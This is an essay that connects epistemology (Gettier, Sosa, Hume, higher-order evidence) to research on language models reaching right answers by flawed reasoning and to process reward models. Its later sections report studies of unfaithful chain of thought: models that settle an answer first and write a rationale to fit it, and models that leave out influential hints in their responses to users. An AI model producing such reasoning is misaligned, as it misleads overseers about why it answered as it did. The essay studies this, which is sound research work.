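If we judge a process by how often it succeeds, reasoning comes close to counting as good just because it gets right answers. Goldman considers a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but most people would hesitate to call the resulting beliefs justified. He suggests several replies, such as judging processes by how they perform in our world, and admits he is unsure which is best. Monte Carlo labels face a similar objection because they are also based on success rates.

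#### Which process counts?

Reliability is measured for a type of process, but the process behind any belief belongs to many types. Goldman noticed this difficulty, now called the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later developed it with the example of Smith, who looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that produces his belief is an instance of perception, of vision, and of seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each of these types may have a different success rate.

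The reliability of digit-striking depends on how the method is described. The student who got 1/4 from 16/64 was simplifying a fraction, which most people do fairly well. The student was also striking out a shared digit, which works for one in ninety of the fractions discussed earlier, and, more specifically, striking out the sixes in 16/64, which works every time. The chance success rate, g, raises the same difficulty, because its value depends on which set of flawed solutions one counts.

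Erik Olsson replies by looking at how people actually classify processes. In experiments by psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people naming an object overwhelmingly chose a word of middling generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". In one of her studies, at least 530 of 540 responses agreed on the same middle-level word. Olsson suggests that people converge in the same way on how someone formed a belief. Martin Jönsson tested this by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions. Viewers tended to agree on the verb for what each character had done, and were more inclined to call a belief justified when they thought the process was reliable.

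Most people would presumably describe the student as cancelling the sixes and count the belief as unjustified. That description explains their verdict, but it doesn't show that they picked the type that matters. James Beebe tries to settle the question without relying on opinion. He starts with the broadest type of mental procedure involved and narrows it until further division makes no difference to the success rate. But the four fractions for which digit-striking works would then form their own group, with a success rate of 100%, and the student would be justified after all. Julien Dutant and Olsson object on these grounds, arguing that Beebe's proposal either fails to pick out a single type or makes a belief count as reliably formed exactly when it is true.

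Deduction avoids part of the problem. A rule of inference is valid only if it never leads from truth to falsehood, so its failure on 16/65 is enough to reject digit-striking, however often it works elsewhere. But we still have to know which rule the person followed, and as Ponens and Lacy show, we can't tell that from a single correct argument.

### Being right because of skill

In *Knowing full well*, Ernest Sosa (2008) treats belief as a kind of performance, like shooting an arrow. He calls a belief accurate if it is true, adroit if it is competent, and apt if it is true because it is competent. He holds that knowledge, at least of a basic kind, is apt belief.

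An archer's shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. In the case that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations* recounts from a later book of Sosa's, an archer shoots skilfully, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and another gust blows it back onto the target. The archer was skilful and the arrow hit, but the second gust deserves the credit. The same three questions separate several of the cases so far:

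| Case | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 and gets 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A student strikes out the sixes and gets 1/4 | Yes | No | No |
| Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins | Yes | Yes | No |
| A doctor reasons well from the symptoms to the wrong diagnosis | No | Yes | No |

The number c estimates accuracy, and v roughly estimates adroitness, except that Smith was adroit even though his argument was unsound. Neither number directly measures aptness, since a judge could be certain that the archer was skilful and that the arrow hit without knowing about the wind. In deduction, adroitness and accuracy come closer to ensuring aptness, because sound reasoning guarantees a true conclusion, so someone who reaches a conclusion by reasoning soundly is not right by luck. A belief can still be accurate without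 being apt if a premise is false, as Smith's was, or if the person has a sound argument but believes the conclusion for some other reason, as Miss Not did.

### Can doubt about reasoning destroy every belief?

Gettier and Sosa judge the believer from outside, with all the facts. People judging themselves have to decide what to do with a belief when they start to doubt the reasoning behind it. This is sometimes easy, as when someone who doubts digit-striking confirms the answer by multiplying 4 by 16. It is harder when people have no other support for the conclusion.

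In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that such doubt ought to spread without limit. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. A mathematician who has just found a proof should therefore trust it only as far as their past record allows. But their judgement of that record is also fallible, so they should correct for that too, then correct that correction, and so on. Each correction reduces their confidence, and Hume concludes that a person who followed the rules of logic would end with "a total extinction of belief".

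Hume doesn't think this ever happens. He writes that nature compels people to judge just as it compels them to breathe. After one or two corrections, the thought becomes strained and loses its influence on the mind. Hume takes this to support his view that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. His answer explains why people go on believing things, but it doesn't show whether they are entitled to.

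A better reply is that the argument is wrong about probability. Doubting an estimate is not always a reason to lower it. Suppose a mathematician thinks that 90% of their proofs are correct, then realises that the true figure is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. The chance that a new proof is correct is still 90%, because the two possibilities average out. Estimates close to 100% are different, since most of the room for error is below them. Similarly, Ord and colleagues found that almost any correction to a risk of one in a billion would raise it. But even infinitely many reductions need not bring confidence down to zero. If the first doubt multiplies confidence by 0.99, the next by 0.999, the next by 0.9999 and so on, the result never falls below 0.988. Hume assumes the opposite when he says that no finite quantity can survive being reduced infinitely many times.

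The philosopher David Stove called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", a verdict that *Scepticism with regard to Reason* describes as extreme but not untypical. Still, the argument's first step holds up, since a mathematician's past mistakes do bear on how far to trust a new proof. Hume also points out that merchants lay out their accounts so that errors show up, rather than relying only on their accountant's skill.

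### Staying confident while doubting the reasoning

Recent philosophers have concentrated on that first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates their debate with the case of Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She works out from her gauges and maps that she does. Her evidence supports this to degree 0.99, and she has assessed it correctly. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs pilots' reasoning but leaves them feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

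David Christensen argues that Aisha should become much less confident that she has enough fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well she is reasoning. It doesn't bear directly on the fuel, so someone safely on the ground with the same readings could remain 99% confident. But Aisha can't dismiss the worry by arguing that the readings show there is enough fuel, that this is just what she concluded, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. To rule out that kind of argument, Christensen says she has to set aside the calculation she has come to doubt. She is then left with the fact that pilots in her position are right half the time, which suggests a confidence of about 50%.

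Thomas Kelly objects that this makes it too easy to be rational. Suppose another pilot gets the calculation wrong, notices the altitude and also drops to 0.5. The two end up equally confident, even though only one made a mistake. Christensen replies that more than their final confidence counts, and that the pilot who did every step properly is still more rational.

#### The case for splitting the levels

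Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that Christensen's view leads to a contradiction. The problem is clearest if Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel. Noticing the altitude adds to her evidence without removing any, so her evidence still entails that she has enough fuel. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, Aisha must believe that she has enough fuel, but on Christensen's view she must also suspend judgement about it.

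Adding an exception for people with good reason to doubt themselves would lead to a series of further exceptions, because Aisha could also get evidence that she was misapplying the amended rule, and then the next one. At some point there has to be a rule that self-doubt can't override. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why the original rule, to believe what the evidence supports, shouldn't have that status from the start.

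She concludes that doubts about reasoning should affect only beliefs about reasoning. Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel, while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Philosophers call this position level-splitting. Level-splitting would let Aisha keep a high c and a low v even though she has no other way to check the answer.

Timothy Williamson, who also defends level-splitting, gives an example that makes it look more natural. Chloe glances at a clock with no markings and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand points to 20, but she can't see its position that precisely. She should be most confident in 20 and less confident in minutes further away, say 0.5 for minute 20, 0.2 each for 19 and 21, and 0.05 each for 18 and 22.

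Chloe can work out that these levels are right only if the hand is at 20. If it were at 19, the right confidence in 20 would be 0.2, and if it were at 18, it would be 0.05. Weighting each possibility by how likely she thinks it is gives

0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 2 × (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.335

So her confidence in 20 is 0.5, while her best estimate of how confident she should be is 0.335. She knows that her confidence can't be too low and may well be too high. Yet lowering it would be a mistake, because her evidence supports exactly 0.5.

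Some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker and Declan Smithies, reject the example because they think a rational person can't be uncertain about what their evidence is or what it supports.

#### The case against it

Sophie Horowitz, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, argues that level-splitting is irrational in Aisha's case. She calls it epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement, because Aisha would believe something while thinking that her evidence probably doesn't support it.

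In Horowitz's main argument, Aisha makes twenty such flights and stays confident in her calculation each time. She could then compare her twenty answers with what she believes about the fuel, find that they all match, and credit herself with a perfect record. If pilots at that height are right half the time, the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is about one in a million, so she could conclude, without ever checking the tank, that altitude doesn't affect her. If it was rational to stay confident on each flight, it is hard to say where her reasoning goes wrong.

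Horowitz does accept that akrasia can be rational in cases like the clock. Chloe's confidence in 20 is too high only if the hand is somewhere other than 20, and her 0.5 already allows for that possibility. Her doubt about her own rationality gives her no new information about the hand. The clock case doesn't show that Aisha can ignore her altitude, because the altitude is new information about her chance of being right.

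Christensen's view allows some akrasia too. Someone might have good reason to doubt his principle that higher-order evidence should change people's beliefs, for example because equally able philosophers reject it. The principle would then seem to count against itself. Christensen answers that the principle can be correct, and people can be required to follow it, even when they reasonably doubt it. But someone who follows a principle they doubt will also doubt that the resulting beliefs are rational.

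The disagreement over Aisha is about whether her readings can still support her conclusion once she doubts her ability to interpret them. Lasonen-Aarnio holds that they can, so the conclusion remains well supported however badly she may have calculated. Aisha would then be like the student who multiplies 4 by 16 and no longer relies on striking digits. But the student's check works whether or not the original method did, while Aisha can interpret her gauges only with the same impaired judgement. Christensen's answer therefore seems the better guide to what she should do, especially if she has passengers. When someone can reach an answer only through the suspect reasoning, doubt about that reasoning should lower their confidence in the answer.

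### Applying definitions of knowledge to language models

In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet. They then asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, scores of 4 or 5 count as agreement and scores of 1 or 2 as disagreement.

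| A model knows a claim if the claim is true and... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| it is in the model's store of knowledge (knowledge is basic and has no further definition) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
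| the model believes it purely because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| the model probably believes it and its relevant consequences, and these are true | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Only the two most popular definitions, which require a rationale or an aim at the truth, set conditions on how the model came to its belief. The others depend only on what the model believes and whether it is true. The definition that requires aiming at the truth comes from virtue epistemology, Sosa's tradition. It would exclude Miss Not, because her belief came from prejudice, but Fierro and colleagues say that how to test whether a model meets it is an open question. They suggest tracing an answer back to training data that the model can identify as reliable, or examining the model's internal workings to tell recall from guessing.

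Philosophers were more sceptical than computer scientists about whether the models of the time knew anything. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% of computer scientists. More people in both groups thought that such models could know things in principle (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

Fierro and colleagues also tested the definitions on a small open model, Llama-3-8B, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the claim, but it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. It therefore failed the definition in the first row, which is stricter than the phrase "true belief" suggests. It passed the definition in the last row because the rule that mammals don't lay eggs is right most of the time.

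Fierro and colleagues tested for a rationale by asking the model to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals. It listed the mammalian features that platypuses have and noted that they lack some others. Because the steps were correct, Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model had justified knowledge, though they add that such steps need checking before they can count as a justification. But even correct steps show only that the model can produce good reasons for its answer, which is closer to propositional than to doxastic justification. Miss Not could pass the same test by reciting the evidence against Mansour. To show that a model believes something for the reasons it gives, a researcher would also need evidence that those reasons produced the answer.

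## How often, and why, do models reach right answers by flawed reasoning?

A program can check an answer quickly, but checking the reasoning takes someone who understands the problem and reads every step. Studies that check reasoning this way tend to be small, and most use math and science problems. They usually report a false-positive rate, the share of right answers that come with flawed reasoning.

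The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with g, the share of flawed solutions that reach the right answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied texts, reports that 49.5% of solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still end in the right answer, which is an estimate of g. The false-positive rate also depends on how often the model reasons badly. If v is the share of solutions that are sound and c is the share with right answers, the false-positive rate is (1 − v)g/c.

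### Reading solutions to contest problems

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, are a different group from the makers of PRIME. They tested three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH (school competitions), AIME (a harder American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999) and Omni-MATH (olympiads). People then read the solutions that had right answers and looked for four kinds of error. Wang and colleagues give an example of each:

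- **Jump in reasoning.** Llama-3.1-70B answered an AIME question about subsets by listing seven steps, such as simplifying a formula it had not derived. It carried out none of them and then gave the right answer, 245.
- **Logical error.** A Qwen model had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It assumed values for the expression at 0, ½ and 1, and got 17. This is correct, but the model never showed that other values couldn't give more.
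- **Calculation error.** The same model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated 3.318 instead of 3.847, and the whole-number part is 3 either way.
- **Conceptual error.** A problem defined a number as a tower of twenty-four 24s, each the exponent of the one below, and asked for its last digit. The model used a tower of four. Both numbers end in 6.

Logical errors were the most common flaw. The general-purpose models had higher false-positive rates on AIME than the mathematical ones, and being larger didn't offset this. Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

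Wang and colleagues report false positives, which are right answers reached by flawed reasoning, for two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 90 AIME problems. Each model wrote 256 solutions per problem, and a reward model picked the best one. The first model, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers, got 30.0% of the problems right, and 25.9% of those right answers (7 of 27) were false positives. The second got 27.8% right, with 16.0% false positives (4 of 25). The first model therefore had two more right answers than the second but one fewer sound solution, 20 compared with 21. These numbers are too small to show that rewarding only the answer makes reasoning worse, but they do show that false positives can change which model looks better.

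The largest Qwen model had a higher false-positive rate on harder sets of problems. We should expect some rise even if flawed solutions are no more likely to be right on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 20% of the time on both an easy and a hard test, and sound reasoning always does. If 90% of solutions to the easy test are sound, then another 2% are right despite flawed reasoning, and the false-positive rate is 2/92, or about 2%. If only 30% of solutions to the hard test are sound, then another 14% are right despite flawed reasoning, and the rate is 14/44, or about 32%.

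#### Taking more attempts

Developers often improve a model's results by letting it try a problem many times. When Wang and colleagues did this, accuracy generally rose whether they counted right answers (automatic accuracy) or only those with acceptable reasoning (manual accuracy). But manual accuracy stayed lower no matter how many solutions they sampled.

False positives matter even more for Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem soundly, but 1% of its attempts reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The chance of at least one right answer is 47% in 64 attempts and almost 100% in 1,024. Researchers often treat Pass@N as the score a model could reach if something could reliably pick its best attempt. Wang and colleagues found that Pass@N was far higher than the score for the solutions their reward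 model picked, but the gap was much smaller when they also required acceptable reasoning.

They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model that thinks at length before writing up its solution. Only 2 of its 69 right answers had errors in the write-up, and in both cases the preceding thinking was correct. That rate isn't comparable with the others because the annotators judged only the write-ups, many of which left out details needed to check the reasoning.

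### Six kinds of flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that they had trained by rewarding right answers. They collected four solutions to each of 170 contest problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways in which flawed reasoning had led to right answers, and four annotators checked the solutions and revised the list. It has six categories:

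| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divide by x without checking that x isn't 0. The solution happens to be x = 2. | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Get a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the question asks for the sum of the top and bottom. Both give 29. | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Check that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and conclude that it always is. | 21 |
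| Miracle step | After some confused working, write the correct x = 1003 with no derivation. | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assume that a triangle is equilateral in order to find its largest area. The largest one happens to be equilateral. | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Get x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x. | 15 |

Mang and colleagues also use the student who strikes out the sixes in 16/64 as an example of numerical coincidence.

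The comparison between the annotators' verdicts and an automatic judge's included 403 of this model's right answers. The annotators found flawed reasoning in 152 of them (38%). Across this model and a second version of it, they found flawed reasoning in 44 of 316 right answers to MATH problems (14%) and 124 of 236 to olympiad problems (53%). This fits the link with difficulty that Wang and colleagues found, though the rate for AIME was slightly lower than for an easier competition (41% against 45%).

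Mang and colleagues then compared the standard Pass@N with a verified version, which requires at least one attempt to have both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, the standard score was about 58% and the verified score was 26.7%. The verified score barely rose after about 64 attempts.

Gemini is a stricter judge than the annotators. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions they had accepted, and accepted only 9 of the 304 they had rejected. Its wrong rejections could make the gap between the scores look larger than it is. But its wrong acceptances can matter more over hundreds of attempts, because a problem counts as solved if Gemini accepts even one solution, so the verified score could well be too high. A judge that wrongly accepts 3% of flawed solutions has a 95% chance of accepting at least one of a hundred,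 if its mistakes are independent.

#### Stronger models on selected problems

To see whether stronger models make the same mistakes, Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 answered each question once, and people read the solutions. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26, and o4-mini in 12 of 25.

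The selection favours questions whose answers are easy to reach by flawed reasoning, so these rates don't apply to questions in general. Also, o4-mini wrote very terse solutions, which may have made its reasoning look worse than it was. But the models did make real errors. One question asked for the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers. Gemini and Claude worked out some early rows, noticed that row 21 matched row 1, and concluded without proof that the pattern repeats. In a geometry question, all four models overlooked that the points on a line could come in a different order.

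### What counts as a flaw

In one problem from Mang and colleagues' study, a point goes through six rounds of the same three moves: a reflection in the x-axis, a shift up by 2, and a reflection in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The small model counted each move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because every two rounds return the point to where it was. The second version of the model identified this pattern and derived the answer properly, but then miscalculated one point while checking its work.

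Mang and colleagues count both solutions as false positives. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer, so they might well have accepted the second. Their line between minor and serious errors is not sharp, though, since they did count the wrong value for ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as a false positive. The choice of standard could still make a large difference, because outcome irrelevance and neglected preconditions, which often leave the main argument intact, make up 49 of the 131 flaws in the table.

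Automatic scoring can produce even higher rates. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 solutions from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of right answers came with flawed reasoning. Even on grade-school arithmetic problems, the range was 44% to 63%. A lower threshold would have reduced all these figures.

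### Newer models

Asking for a proof is a stricter test than asking for a solution. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) had people check the proofs that accompanied correct final answers to contest problems. Only 59.5% of these proofs were correct for OpenAI's o3, notably fewer than for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, although all three models had similar accuracy on final answers. On the research-level problems of *IMProofBench* (2025), GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers but produced a complete solution in only an estimated 49% of cases. The two figures may cover different sets of questions, so the difference between them isn't a false-positive rate.

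For problems with a final answer, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports how three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They got 154 of 237 answers right. The 24 flawed solutions mentioned earlier are 16% of these right answers. In eight of the 24, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven, it was a slip in numbers or algebra that didn't change the result.

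Only two of the 154 right answers (1.3%) had solutions that failed to support them. One was to a question about whether the last of three quantities goes up or down when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. The model said "down" because the amplitude decreases. But the last quantity was the resonance frequency, which also goes down, because the mute adds mass.

The figure is low partly because this study did not count a missing proof as an error unless the solution stated something false. Under this rule, Llama's list of seven steps for the AIME problem might have passed. Errors were also hard to judge. Physicists and a pair of language models independently reviewed many of the same solutions, and they disagreed about whether there was an error in about a fifth of them, which is more than the 16% the study was trying to measure.

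*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked instead for shortcuts that replace the reasoning a problem is meant to test. Eleven models answered hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of three language models judged the solutions. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% of right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from the much older GPT-4.1.

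Some shortcuts are sound. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and finds six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right, which makes the reasoning sound in this report's terms.

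The panel also made mistakes. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that subject experts had confirmed and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. But if the panel's error rates held everywhere, that would be true only where shortcuts made up more than about 30% of solutions, because below that level false alarms would outnumber missed shortcuts.

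The four studies that looked for flaws behind right answers, apart from those on proofs and the one with automatic scores, used different rules:

| Study | Does a harmless slip count? | Does a missing justification count? | Share of right answers flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Annotators could ignore it | Yes | 16% and 26% for two small models on AIME |
| Mang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 38% for one small model on contest problems |
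| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | Yes | No | 16% for three leading models on physics |
| Ren and colleagues | No | Only at the step the problem is meant to test | 8% to 44% for eleven models on mathematics and science |

The table can't show whether models have improved, because the models, problems and rules all changed together. Ren and colleagues gave successive versions of three model families the same problems, which allows a better comparison. Shortcuts became less common with each new version of GPT and Gemini. They also declined in Claude Opus up to version 4.7, then rose from 20% to 35% of solutions in version 4.8. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers.

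### Where the right answers come from

Some errors are harmless because nothing later depends on them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps in a model's reasoning served as premises for later ones and found that most erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. For some models this was much more common on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, than on AIME. A model can write down the wrong structure for a molecule and still pick the right option, because there are only a few to choose from.

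Miracle steps need a different explanation, since the correct result appears without any working that leads to it. To test whether the model could produce such answers without reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it give only a final answer and listed its 64 most probable candidates. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

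Mang and colleagues think memorisation contributes significantly to this. On their account, the question and its answer were in the training data, and the model gives the memorised answer without being able to reconstruct the derivation. Blind guessing can't explain the result, because 64 different guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The problems weren't simply easy either, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on its first try even with reasoning.

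They also consider whether the model uses features of the question to narrow down the possible answers. They argue that this would work less well on olympiad problems, whose answers include formulas and sets of numbers, yet the right answer appeared on the list about as often for those problems as for AIME problems.

The candidates leave more room for educated guessing than this suggests. For an AIME problem with the answer 540, they included 480, 600, 840, 900, 960, 1,080 and 1,200. Like 540, these are all multiples of 60, and the last two are too large to be AIME answers. This looks more like a sense of what kind of number to expect than a memory of the answer. A model that remembered the answer would presumably rank it near the top, so finding it among the top 64 is weak evidence of memory. Testing the model on problems published after its training would better distinguish guessing from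 memory. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as a correlation.

Ren and colleagues found both recall and guesswork in the solutions they examined. In physics, 66% of shortcuts involved asserting a formula that the model should have derived. In chemistry, 60% involved proposing an answer, often from memory, and checking only that it fitted the information given. One model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed".

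Models seem to reach right answers by flawed reasoning mostly when they are stuck. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them say when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems they got right without a shortcut fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, which the models could rarely replace with a proper derivation.

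Training on final answers alone also rewards memorized and guessed answers, so Mang and colleagues trained the second version of their model on scores for its reasoning.

### Reasoning written to fit an answer

A model may settle on an answer first and then write a convincing argument for it, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint in the prompt could change a model's answer without its chain of thought mentioning the hint. Later studies, including one by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), found further signs of post-hoc reasoning.

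Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained linear probes on five small models' activations from just before the reasoning began, to predict the models' eventual answers to questions with two options. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 in all but one case. On logical deduction, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on deduction, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. On these questions, the models apparently worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

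Cox and colleagues then altered the activations during the reasoning to push the models towards the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and more reliably than random changes of the same size did. The written reasoning changed too. Sometimes a model invented a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and drew a conclusion that followed from it. At other times it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

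The experiment shows that these models can produce reasoning to fit an answer, but it doesn't show how often they do this without interference. An early answer also isn't always final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading argument, every model changed its answer more than half the time. A model trained to reason at length was also much harder to push towards a different answer.

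In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compared the reasoning that models gave for opposite answers to the same question. Eight models answered factual questions after reading a document with a false claim, under two different instructions about how to treat it. In 71 cases, a model accepted the claim under one instruction and rejected it under the other. In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled under both instructions that Tsutomu Seki is an astronomer who codiscovered a comet and also plays the guitar, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician under only one of them.

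The similarity between the two pieces of reasoning was 0.78, only slightly below the 0.82 for pairs that reached the same answer, while unrelated answers averaged 0.14. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the written argument is a poor guide to why a model decided as it did. That may be too strong, because similarity scores can miss a short difference that matters, such as a "not". The instructions also differed, so a model could reasonably treat the same facts differently. GPT-4o was an exception, as its reasoning changed noticeably when its answer did.

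Readers may also see only part of what a model writes. According to Jeripity Venkata, Yüksel and colleagues' 2026 study of twelve reasoning models found that the models acknowledged an influential hint 87.5% of the time in their thinking, but only 28.6% in their responses to users.

So judging the text is not always the same as judging the computation that produced the answer. A model might remember that 16/64 is 1/4 and then write out the division by 16. The text should get a v near 1, even though the model didn't use the division to get the answer. The reverse happened in the two DeepSeek solutions, where the thinking was correct but the write-ups contained errors. A reader who wants to learn the method can rely on v for the text. But predicting whether the model will simplify the next fraction correctly requires knowing how it got this answer, and even a perfect reading of the text may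 not reveal that.

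## What do step-by-step reward models measure?

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, but whether those scores estimate v depends on its training labels. A PRM trained on human judgments of each step learns to estimate whether steps are correct, while one trained on success rates learns a form of c for each step.

### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a language model's solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. They released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. A PRM trained on these labels predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the product of those probabilities estimates v for the whole solution.

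Lightman and colleagues compared this PRM with an ORM trained on final answers. For each problem, each model chose one solution from many, and the PRM's choice had the right answer more often. The comparison helped make PRMs popular, but it checked only final answers, so it didn't show that the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sound.

Because human labels are expensive, researchers looked for labels that a computer could produce.

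### Labels from success rates

Monte Carlo labels require only a problem with a known answer. A language model writes K continuations from a step, and a program checks where each one ends up. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, set out the two usual ways to turn the results into a label:

soft label = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / K

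hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

Suppose a solution contains the step 17 × 20 = 350. The product is 340, but the model corrects the mistake in seven of eight continuations, so the step's soft label is 7/8, or 0.875. Now suppose a solution to an olympiad problem starts with a valid substitution that leaves a difficult equation, and the model solves the equation in only one of eight continuations. That step's soft label is 1/8, or 0.125. The wrong step's soft label is seven times as high as the valid step's, and the hard label is 1 for both.

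Striking out the sixes in 16/64 would get a label of 1 without any repair, because every continuation would presumably answer 1/4.

In effect, these labels estimate answer confidence before the solution reaches an answer. The estimate also depends on which model finishes the solution. A stronger model would repair more mistakes and solve more of the difficult equations, so both labels in the example would go up even though the steps were the same.

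Labeling a step from only a few continuations adds noise. With eight continuations, a valid step that leads to the right answer 10% of the time gets a hard label of 0 with probability 0.43, the probability that all eight fail. A flawed step that the model recovers from 20% of the time gets a hard label of 1 with probability 0.83, the probability that at least one succeeds.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with people's judgements on part of PRM800K. They used seven Qwen models to write the continuations, and the two matched on only 61% to 67% of steps. Size made little difference. Among the general-purpose models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached 61%, and the one with 32 billion reached 63%.

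They then had another language model look for continuations that succeeded by correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. This change would fix the label for 17 × 20 = 350. It wouldn't help with the difficult equation, because a continuation can fail whether or not the earlier step was wrong, or with the sixes, because no later step corrects them.

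### Two tests that disagree

Developers have mostly judged PRMs by best-of-N selection, in which the PRM picks one of N solutions to each problem and is scored by how often its pick has the right answer.

ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, directly tests how well a checker judges steps. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four sources, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiads, with human labels marking the first wrong step, if any. The checker has to find that step or report that there isn't one. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a checker that approves everything scores 0.

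The two tests can rank PRMs in opposite orders. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained PRMs with 7 billion parameters on labels from different sources:

| Source of the labels | Training solutions | Right answers with best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
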